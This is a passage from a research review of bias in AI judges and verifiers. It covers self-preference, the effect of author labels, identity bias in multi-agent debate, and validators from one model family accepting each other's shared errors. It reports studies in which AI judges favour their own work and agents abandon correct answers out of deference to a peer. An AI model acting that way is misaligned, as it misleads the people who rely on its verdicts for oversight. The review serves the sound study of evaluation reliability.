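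Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that matching is hard to do well and tried two alternatives. In the stricter one, the other model had to give the same wrong final answer as the judge, so that only the working differed. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight judges scored zero or below. This is probably the study's best evidence that some large models prefer their own work for reasons other than the final answer.

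The other 45 points in the worked example still matter to anyone who relies on the verdicts. If a judge votes for another model's wrong answer because it shares the mistaken belief, it will also overrule correct answers, as the graders that rejected their answer keys did. Such a judge could consistently favour one system over another without preferring its own work. The remedy would then be a judge that knows the subject better, and hiding who wrote each answer wouldn't help.

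### Familiar text, style and training data

The perplexity proposal offers a testable explanation for the preference that remains. If familiarity is the whole cause, a judge should show no self-preference between two texts that it finds equally predictable. *Who Judges Matters* builds this test into its design by recording how probable the judge finds each answer, then checking how much the estimated bias changes after accounting for that probability.

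Chen, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of style directly. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous, and removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of gold judges. They report that the rewriting barely changed the content. With the attractive style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and that of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 3.3 to 1.4.

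Style may cause more than half of the smaller model's bias, but a change in answer quality could also explain the lower DBG score. A judge whose choices are partly random gets a lower score whenever the two sets of answers become closer in quality. If DeepSeek-V3 tidied up the weaker model's prose, the score would fall even if style had never affected the judge's choices. An evaluator quality baseline on the rewritten answers could separate these explanations.

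Training data also affects self-preference. Language models first learn from a huge body of general text (pre-training), and developers then train them to follow instructions and hold conversations (post-training). Chen, Wang and colleagues found self-preference in models that had only gone through pre-training, so post-training can't be its only source. When they post-trained two different types of model on the same data, self-preference fell in both, perhaps because the models then wrote more alike. They also found that judges give the words in their own answers more weight in their internal calculations, which is known as attention. This extra weight may contribute to self-preference, but it could equally be a by-product of familiarity.

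In all these experiments, the judge sees only the text of the answer, with no author named. A name on the answer can bias the judge in either direction, as the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates.

### Newer measures and newer models

Most of the judges discussed so far date from 2024. Two studies from April 2026 tested newer ones, and each controlled for answer quality in a different way.

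Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, looked at judges that work through a checklist and mark each item as passed or failed. For programming, they used 177 problems from LiveCodeBench and turned each of 5,685 hidden tests into a checklist item. The judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test, and running the program gave the truth. They then calculated

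ratio = rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own failures ÷ average rate at which it wrongly passes unrelated models' failures

A judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, and that of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B was about 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8 and Gemma 3 27B's was 1.0. Qwen3-235B, at 0.8, was if anything harder on itself. Judges also showed some leniency toward models from their own family.

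GPT-5's ratio of 20 is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, so it rarely passes anyone's faulty code. A ratio of 20 could mean 20% against 1%, or 2% against 0.1%. The ratio also doesn't account for difficulty. GPT-5 fails on problems it finds hard and is likely to misjudge, while many of the weaker models' failures will be on problems it can solve easily. Pombal and colleagues report that judges still favour themselves after controlling for difficulty, so some of the effect is probably real, but Roytburg and colleagues' objection still applies to the figure of 20. On IFEval, where a program can check whether a reply obeys instructions such as "no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 2.5.

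Where there is no objective check, self-preference can still be large enough to change a ranking. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with checklists that would normally need a doctor's judgement, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did. Across all the judges, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Companies do use their own models in this way. For example, Anthropic's models supplied the ratings for its September 2026 index of how much of the company's AI research Claude leads.

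Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer out of 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both recommend cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

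Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times − share of pairs of *other* models' answers in which it picks a pre-selected one both times

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in only 19.3% of pairs, against 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral. However, seven of the 20 did poorly on a preliminary test with pairs of clearly unequal quality, four of them near chance, so their results mean little. Among the 13 competent judges, six favoured themselves and four favoured others by more than 8 points, while three fell in between, and better models were not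 consistently fairer.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove a judge's general preference for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts every pair of other models twice, once with each model's answer pre-selected. A judge that always chose the longer answer would therefore pick the pre-selected one half the time. If that judge also wrote unusually long answers, it would pick its own far more than half the time, and the method would record a large self-preference. So the baseline corrects for inconsistent verdicts but not for general preferences. LongCat's 30.7 points may partly reflect a preference for the kind of answer it writes, and Claude's negative score may have a similar cause.

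### Résumés with the same facts

Self-preference could also affect people who never see the judge. Job applicants use language models to polish their résumés, and employers use them to screen applicants. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés written by people before these tools became common and had seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, produce new versions of each one. The models then chose between versions of the same candidate's résumé, and the researchers controlled for content quality.

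Most of the models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. Xu and colleagues found a bias of 67% to 82% in the major models, with GPT-4o the highest. They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

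When both versions came from AI models, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own by 69% over Llama's and by 28% over GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference for their own. This suggests that much of GPT-4o's bias against human-written résumés is a general preference for AI-polished prose. Applicants who write without AI would be at a disadvantage whether a judge prefers its own prose or AI prose in general. But if the preference is general, using a different AI model from the judge would hurt an applicant much less than using none.

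### Attempts to reduce the bias

Asking the judge to reason before it decides is the obvious remedy, and the evidence for it is inconsistent. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates of all. Roytburg and colleagues then tested step-by-step reasoning against their baseline. On MMLU, the difference for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but on MATH500 the difference for Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 to 18.4. (The runs with and without reasoning have very different numbers of examples, so these comparisons are rough.)

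Their test covered ordinary models instructed to reason, not models trained to reason, so the strongest result from 2025 still hasn't been checked this way. The newer studies aren't encouraging. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B had a slightly larger bias than the ordinary one, 12.4 points versus 9.0. Reasoning may well help a judge find its own mistakes, which would lower the raw rate of harmful verdicts, without making it fairer about the mistakes it misses.

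Yang and colleagues had more success by breaking the verdict into parts. Their judge compares the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of the five wins overall. In four models with a high bias, this cut the bias by 31.5% on average, while the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Much of that average comes from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction in the other three was below 20%.

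Adding other judges also helps. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. This reduced self-preference on IFEval and maintained or improved accuracy, but some bias remained. Xu and colleagues had the screening model vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing, and separately told the screening model to ignore where a résumé came from. These two measures reduced the bias against human résumés by 17% to 63%, depending on the model.

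## The same text under a different author's name

In most of the experiments on self-preference, the judge was not told who wrote the text, but in working systems it often is. A code reviewer may see which agent opened the pull request, and a model revising a draft may be told in its instructions that it wrote the draft.

The label-swap test measures how much an author's name affects a judge's score. A researcher shows the judge a text under one name, then the identical text under another, and repeats both many times because a model's score for the same text can vary between runs.

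label effect = average score under name A − average score under name B

The text is the same both times, so its quality, length and style cancel out.

### Crossing the label with the real author

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style from affecting the scores, the researchers had each model pick 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients, such as events, characters and settings, instead of writing prose. The judges then scored each set of 20 from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling.

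For each judge, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets that it had scored nearly equally when the sets were unlabeled. Each pair contained one of the judge's own sets and one from another model. The judge then scored every set under both labels, "your own selection" and "another language model".

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
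| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average score by 0.43 points. The real author moved it by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The second result is partly built in. The researchers had paired sets that the judge already scored alike, so any unlabelled preference for its own choices had gone into the matching. They treat the 0.02 as a check that the matching worked, which is the right way to read it. (A separate analysis of the unlabelled scores also found no overall self-preference, once it allowed for the quality of each model's sets and excluded two judges that barely told the sets apart. On every criterion, at least 81% of those two judges' ratings fell on two adjacent scores.)

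All ten judges scored text higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. Compared with unlabelled text, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points on average and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap was a penalty for the "other" label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro added 0.44 points to text labelled as its own and applied no penalty, while GPT-5.5 gave no bonus and took 0.34 points off text labelled as another model's. Deleting the words "your own" from a prompt would therefore reduce DeepSeek's bias but not GPT-5.5's.

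The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals written by the same ten models, after a different model had rewritten them all in one style. On a 10-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and made no clear difference to expected effectiveness. As a share of the scale, the effect on the overall score is about 30% as large as the effect for story ingredients.

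Simple self-preference doesn't easily explain the drop in feasibility scores. Perhaps a judge that rates a proposal as bolder also rates it as harder to carry out, though nobody has tested that. A label can raise a proposal's score on one criterion and lower it on another, so a pipeline that filters on feasibility would penalise work labelled as the judge's own.

Real authorship had no significant effect on any of the five scores. For feasibility, though, its estimated effect (0.13) was as large as the label's. That estimate is much less certain because it comes from comparing different proposals, which also vary in other ways, whereas the label's effect comes from comparing each proposal with itself under different labels. So the evidence that the label matters is good, and stronger than the evidence that real authorship doesn't.

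### An average that hides the effect

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, borrowed his design from economists who changed the names on CVs to study discrimination in hiring. He gave three judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon) four documents he had written and asked them to score the writing out of 10. Only the filename changed, for instance from "Document.md" to "Document_from_Claude.md". Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

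The effect of the author's name differed considerably across the four documents. On average, Sonnet scored the same document 0.10 points lower under Claude's name than under a rival's, which looks like a small bias against itself.

| Document | Claude's name minus rivals' names, with Sonnet as judge |
|---|---|
| Answer to an exam question | +0.75 |
| Coursework for a teaching certificate | −0.09 |
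| Overview of junior chess in Wales | −0.49 |
| Part of a popular book | −0.56 |

With so many repetitions, chance can't explain these gaps. But four documents are too few to show how common such gaps are, so Popov ran a second study with 90 texts. Models from the same three companies wrote them in response to 30 briefs, and each judge scored each text 12 times under each of eight filenames. All three judges scored the same texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI's name than under a person's name. Argon scored texts from its own model family 0.16 points higher under that family's name than under its rivals' names. For Sol and Sonnet, that difference was about 0.02 points.

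Popov then split the filename's influence into a persistent part, which is the same for every text, and a part that depends on the text. The persistent part accounts for about 63% of the label-related variance in Sol's and Argon's scores, and about 18% in Sonnet's. By this measure, the text-dependent part is the larger one only for Sonnet, although Popov concludes that text-dependent bias is at least as large as persistent bias. For Sol and Argon it is smaller, but still large enough that adding a fixed number of points to every text with an AI's name on it would not correct their scores.

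The effect of a name also depends on how the judge receives the text. Popov's main runs put the filename in the prompt, because the service he used removed it from uploaded files. There, Claude's name raised the score Sonnet gave the exam answer by 0.69 points, compared with no name. When he ran Sonnet inside Claude's own software, the name raised the score by 0.01 with the text in the prompt and lowered it by 0.28 with the text in an uploaded file. This was an informal check on one document, but it suggests that a label effect measured in one system shouldn't be assumed to hold in another. Finding out whether a name changed a particular verdict requires swapping the name on that text, in that system, over many runs.

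### High-status and low-status names

The labels "own" and "other" describe the judge's relation to the author, but a name can also suggest how capable the author is. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) put either "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of otherwise identical answers to 4,500 questions. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the name of GPT-2, the older and weaker model, lowered an answer's score by an average of 0.38 points out of 10, while GPT-4's name raised it by about 0.01. A made-up note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful had a larger effect, lowering the score by 1.56 points.

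Xu and colleagues also studied the hidden states of three of the judges, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it reads. They compared the hidden states for the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue, and calculated the typical difference. When they added that difference to the hidden state for an answer without the cue, the judge scored it as though the cue were there. When they subtracted it from the hidden state for an answer with the cue, the score returned to nearly its original level. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect.

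So the cue changes something specific in the judge's computation, and that change is enough to move the score. The intervention tests covered three kinds of unfavourable cue, so they're better evidence about irrelevant cues in general than about names. A simple detector built on the hidden states also predicted which answers would lose points on three sets of questions it wasn't trained on. It scored 0.82 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. The detector requires access to the judge's internals, which companies that buy a judge as a service don't have.

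### Two agents that revise their answers

In a multi-agent debate, several AI agents answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Each agent is both proposer and validator, and can overrule itself. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates among five copies of the same model, each of which saw one other copy's answer. The usual prompt identifies which answer was the agent's own most recent opinion and which came from another agent.

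In their model of a debate, each agent has an amount of belief in every possible answer. When two agents disagree, each adds weight w(own) to its own previous answer and w(peer) to its peer's. The chance that an agent gives a particular answer in the next round is that answer's share of the new total, T.

conformity = chance of switching to the peer's answer = [belief in the peer's answer + w(peer)] ÷ T

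obstinacy = chance of keeping its own = [belief in its own answer + w(own)] ÷ T

The gap between the two therefore has two sources, the difference in belief and the difference in weight. Only the second depends on whose answer is whose. If the prompt no longer identifies the authors, the agent has no basis for unequal weights and only the difference in belief remains. This gives Choi and colleagues their measure, the identity bias coefficient:

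identity bias = gap with labels − gap without labels = [w(peer) − w(own)] ÷ T

(The last step assumes that removing the labels leaves T unchanged.) A positive value means the agent defers to its peer because it is a peer, and a negative value means the agent keeps its own answer because that answer is its own.

Suppose an agent has 6 units of belief in the right answer and 1 in a wrong one, and gives its peer's answer a weight of 3 and its own a weight of 1. The total, T, is 11. If the agent was wrong and its peer right, it switches with probability 9/11. If it was right and its peer wrong, it switches with probability 4/11. Among copies of one model the two situations are equally common, so the agent switches 59% of the time and keeps its own answer 41% of the time. The gap of 18 points is 2/11, which is the difference in weights divided by T, because the differences in belief cancel.

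Choi and colleagues measured the coefficient on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), medical exam questions from MMLU, sentence completion (HellaSwag) and arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
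| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

Eighteen of the 20 values are positive. In medicine, Qwen2.5-32B switched to its peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

One debate concerns a baby with persistent diarrhoea after a bowel infection. A Llama agent correctly chose a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk. Its peer's reasoning also pointed to lactose, but the peer then gave the letter for fructose intolerance. The first agent worked through the case again and reached the right answer, but then said the other agent had a point and gave the wrong letter. In a run without labels, the agent compared the two arguments and kept the right answer.

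This is the opposite of the result with the story ingredients, where every judge gave higher scores to work labelled as its own. Labelling work as a model's own or another's seems to affect the model in opposite ways when it grades and when it revises. The debate prompt asks for an "updated response", which may suggest that the agent should change something, and the models are mostly older and smaller. Neither result is good evidence of a fixed trait such as vanity or deference.

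Coefficients below about 0.15 could be noise, which leaves 11 of the 20 that are clearly positive. Because the agents are copies, nothing separates an agent's own answer from its peer's once the labels are gone, so the gap should then be zero apart from chance. It was within 0.1 of zero in 17 of the 20 cases, but it reached −0.157 twice, and one of those two gaps accounts for about half of Llama's 0.307 in medicine.

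The anonymous prompt also shuffles the answers, while the usual prompt always puts the agent's own answer first and its peer's second. An agent that favored whichever answer it read last would look deferential under the usual prompt and neutral under the anonymous one, even if it ignored the labels. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the order.

### Fewer corruptions, about the same accuracy

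Choi and colleagues argue that removing the labels makes debate more trustworthy, because it lowers the corruption rate (which they call subversion) by a larger percentage than it lowers the correction rate. For Qwen2.5-32B in medicine, the corruption rate fell by 64.3% and the correction rate by 14.9%.

The worked example explains why. Without labels, the agent gives both answers a weight of 2.

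| | With labels | Without labels | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction rate | 9/11 (82%) | 8/11 (73%) | 11% |
| Corruption rate | 4/11 (36%) | 3/11 (27%) | 25% |

An agent switches to the right answer mostly because it finds that answer convincing, whoever gave it, but it switches to the wrong answer mostly out of deference. Reducing deference therefore prevents a larger share of the switches to wrong answers than of the switches to right ones.

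But both rates fell by nine points. Right agents with wrong peers are as common as wrong agents with right peers, so the lost corrections cancel the avoided corruptions and accuracy doesn't change. Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this for their model, in which removing labels makes agents change their answers less often without improving accuracy. They find much the same in practice, with accuracy "largely unchanged" across the four sets.

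The real agents may do better than the model. If nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's disagreements in medicine were between a right answer and a wrong one, the published figures imply that its corruption rate fell from about 70% to 25% and its correction rate from about 90% to 77%. The agent would then end up right in about 76 of every 100 such disagreements instead of 60. But the gain would apply only to questions where the copies disagree, and a majority vote of all five decides the final answer, so it could easily disappear from the overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it has the largest coefficient.

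Identity bias grew in a second round of debate. It shrank when Qwen2.5-7B faced four peers instead of one, and when the agents had different roles instead of being plain copies.

### Hiding names and shuffling answers

Changing names and order one at a time is one way to separate their effects. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), a method first released as PeerRank, 12 models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. They did the scoring three times.

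| Condition | Names | Order of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle only | visible | random |
| Blind only | hidden | fixed |
| Shuffle and blind | hidden | random |

Subtracting the third condition's scores from the first's gives the effect of names, and subtracting them from the second's gives the effect of a fixed order. Visible names raised some models' scores and lowered others', so being named gave no general advantage. With a fixed order, the model in first place scored 0.39 points more than it did with shuffled answers, while the largest loss among models lower in the list was 0.16 points. Each model always held the same place, so the first-place gain might be different for another model. Order alone can evidently change scores by more than many of the label effects above, so a test that removes names and fixed order together may overstate the effect of names.

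Margalit and colleagues rank the models by their scores in the third condition, leaving out each model's scores for itself. On two sets of questions with known answers, these rankings correlated closely with accuracy, at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 0.87 on GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the models' scores for their own answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.54. The researchers didn't repeat this check with names visible, so the results don't show whether names make the scores more or less accurate.

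A judge may recognize an author even when the name is hidden. Most of the 12 models scored their own answers higher than their peers did, even with names hidden and answers shuffled, and Margalit and colleagues point out that style may reveal the author. In Popov's second study, with no name in the filename, Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than the other scores predicted, and Sol 0.34 higher, while Sonnet scored its own 0.28 lower. The own-family name had a much smaller effect for all three judges. About half the time, a simple program could even identify which of the ten models had chosen a set of story ingredients, though the ingredients contain none of the models' own words. Guessing would be right a tenth of the time. So if a label-swap test finds no effect, the judge could still be biased by the text itself.

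### When a name is evidence

An author's name can also be evidence of whether an answer is right. Suppose a judge can only partly check an answer, and what it sees is three times as likely in a right answer as in a wrong one. Systems A and B from the first section are right 90% and 60% of the time. If A wrote the answer, the odds that it's right are 9 to 1 before reading and 27 to 1 after, or 96%. If B wrote it, they are 1.5 to 1 before and 4.5 to 1 after, or 82%. A careful judge would therefore trust the same text more under A's name. For the same reason, it may be sensible for a judge that can't check an answer itself to mark it down when it's labelled "GPT-2".

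The better a judge can check an answer, the less this excuse applies, and a judge that can verify a proof line by line has no use for the author's name. The excuse also requires the name to be true, and a label-swap test deliberately attaches false ones. The test therefore shows that a verdict depends on the name, but whether the judge was wrong to rely on it depends on how well the name predicts quality in real use. It is hard to imagine what information about Claude would justify Sonnet both adding 0.75 points to an exam answer and taking 0.56 off part of a book.

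Choi and colleagues acknowledge that names can be useful, and they tested whether hiding them stops agents from listening to an expert. They gave copies of Qwen2.5-7B different roles for the medical questions, including a doctor and a general assistant. With labels, agents switched to the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and to the assistant's in 64%. Removing the labels cut both rates by a third. Because the agents hadn't favoured the doctor even with labels, the experiment couldn't show whether hiding names removes a useful preference for experts.

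But the "doctor" was the same model as the assistant with a different instruction, and both got about 80% of the questions right. The published debate prompt doesn't include a peer's role, so the agents may not have known which answer was the doctor's. The rates could also come from as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant. A proper test would need an expert that really is more accurate, truthful labels that the agents can see, and a count of corrections and corruptions with and without those labels.

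## Verifiers from the same model family and from another

A validator can also treat two systems unequally by accepting more of one system's wrong answers. Suppose two systems each give 20 wrong answers out of 100. The validator rejects ten of the first system's wrong answers and five of the second's, and never rejects a right one. It overrules the first system twice as often, and every rejection is correct. The unequal treatment shows only in the wrong answers it accepts, 10 from the first system and 15 from the second, which a count of overrides leaves out.

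This can happen when the validator shares the second system's errors. Models from one family (a developer's line of models, such as Meta's Llama 3 or Alibaba's Qwen2.5) learn from similar data with similar methods, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. A validator is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Unlike a preference for one's own text, this problem affects any answer that contains the shared mistake, whoever wrote it.

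### How much a verifier adds

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, check their own solutions and one another's. The solvers (the proposers) worked on nine sets of problems: logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four sets of questions on common sense, science and social science. The verifiers (the validators) read each problem with a solution, reasoned step by step, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. The prompt described the solution as a student's answer and did not name any model.

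A verifier can raise a solver's accuracy if the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts a solution. With unlimited attempts, Lu and colleagues reason, the final accuracy equals the share of accepted solutions that are right. They therefore define

verifier gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions, it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong, so 82% of accepted solutions are right and the gain is 22 points. If it accepts 60% of wrong solutions instead, the gain drops to 9 points. If it accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, the gain is zero. For a given solver, the gain depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a verifier that rejects many right solutions can still have a high gain, though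 the solver will need more attempts.

The formula can overestimate the gain from trying again. If the solver always gets the same 60 problems right and the same 40 wrong, trying again never helps, but the formula still gives a gain of 22 points. Lu and colleagues treat the calculated gain as a bound and compared it with real resampling of up to ten attempts. Across 144 solver-verifier pairs, those with a higher calculated gain tended to improve more.

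### Checking oneself, a sibling or a stranger

The main comparison used the 21 post-trained models. Verifiers helped least when they checked their own solutions, somewhat more when they checked other models in their family, and most when they checked models from other families. Self-checking had almost no benefit for the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek.

Better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong solutions that came from themselves and their model families. The accuracy score doesn't reflect this because a strong solver's solutions are mostly right, so a verifier that accepts nearly all of them will score well.

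Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that converts a text into numbers representing its meaning. In 108 cross-family pairs, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain fell as the similarity grew. In 24 same-family pairs, greater similarity also went with more false acceptances, but the gains were too small to show a clear trend. A second measure, the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, gave similar results. It is close to perplexity, which researchers have proposed as an explanation for self-preference.

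Some of the difference between self-checking and cross-family checking would exist without any leniency. If the verifier that accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones checks a solver that is right 90% of the time, the gain is 6 points instead of 22, because there are fewer errors to remove. A strong model that checks itself always has a strong solver, while the cross-family average includes many weaker ones. The false acceptance rate doesn't depend on the number of errors in this way, but it still needs a baseline like the one Roytburg and colleagues used for self-preference. Here, the baseline would be how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions to the same problems from an equally good outside model.

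Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the weak results of self-checking. Some models already check their work while solving a problem, so the errors that remain are mostly ones their own checking can't find. The team found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The family labels are also imperfect. The "DeepSeek" models in the experiment are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the outputs of its own reasoning model, so some pairs labeled as cross-family are related. This probably makes the advantage of using a verifier from another family look smaller than it is.

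Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did control for the accuracy of the system under review. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave their true accuracy and a measure of similarity that the researchers call CAPA:

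CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. CAPA also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Goel and colleagues don't claim that similarity causes the leniency. Showing that would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

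Lu and colleagues found larger gains for sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than for questions that depend on knowledge. Checking a fact takes the same knowledge as supplying it, so a verifier that learned the same false fact as the solver won't catch the error.

### A stricter check that looks less biased

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses validators to assess answers to 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Since those questions have no answer key, the researchers first tested the validators on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions with known answers. Five models from three companies answered the exam questions, and the researchers compared the share of answers each validator accepted with the share that was right.

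With simple prompts, every validator was too generous, but in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured its own answers. OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and o3-mini overrated their own answers and one another's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated all the models' answers without favouring any of them.

Nie and colleagues then built a validator with three stages, all run by o3. It first guesses the question from the answer and compares that guess with the real question. It then looks for factual and logical errors, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. Each stage runs three times, and the answer must pass every time. This removed most of the overestimation, including o3's extra overestimation of models from its own family.

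The accuracy, precision and recall that they report for a sample of about 500 answers are enough to reconstruct the counts.

| o3 as validator | Simple prompt | Three-stage check |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the sample | 65 | 64 |
| Answers accepted | 246 | 71 |
| Right answers among those accepted | 51 | 22 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.3 | −0.8 |

The three-stage check accepted 49 wrong answers and rejected 42 right ones. These errors almost cancelled out, so it accepted 71 answers in total, close to the 64 that were right, and hardly overestimated the share of right answers. These counts show no improvement in sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the criterion moved from lenient to strict. So the extra stages probably made o3 less lenient toward models from its own family by making it less lenient toward all models.

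Nie and colleagues still wanted a stricter check, because people had to review whatever passed. Even so, answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed, and of the 91 that people managed to check, only 10 were correct. A common fault was citing a source that doesn't exist.

### Fourteen judges that rarely object

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students and then judge each other's feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. One model's labels came from earlier work, and labelling the other five took about 200 hours.

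Each judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid feedback it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid feedback it rejects. Most of the judges had a TPR above 96% and a TNR below 25%, so they accepted almost all the valid feedback but also more than three quarters of the invalid feedback.

About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, which is slightly worse than using no judge.

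Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest TNR, 53.5%, and the lowest TPR, 83.8%. Its sensitivity (d′) works out to about 1.1, the same as for a judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%. Gemini caught more bad feedback than that judge because it objected more readily, as shown by its criterion of 0.4 compared with 1.2.

A majority vote of the 14 judges doesn't help much, because most of them are reluctant to object. It caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, in which a few rejections are enough to reject a piece of feedback. With a threshold of four out of 14, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid. The largest error in its estimate of any model's share of valid feedback was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the majority vote. (The researchers chose the threshold with the same human labels that they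 used to test it, so it may do less well on new data.)

The veto estimates a model's overall quality much better than it screens individual comments. Out of every 100 comments, of which 7.5 are invalid, it wrongly rejects about 4.2 and wrongly accepts about 5.2. These errors nearly cancel, so its estimate of the share of valid comments is only one percentage point too high, but more than two thirds of the invalid comments still reach the student.

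A lower threshold wouldn't solve this. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, and no veto can catch a fault that none of them reports. If each judge caught a quarter of the invalid feedback and their misses were independent, all 14 would miss the same item only about 2% of the time. Even if each caught just 15%, that would happen only about 10% of the time. A lower threshold could also reject more valid feedback. Only 58% of it got approval from all 14 judges, so a rule that one rejection is enough could throw out as much as 42%.

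### Recovering the true share from a lenient judge

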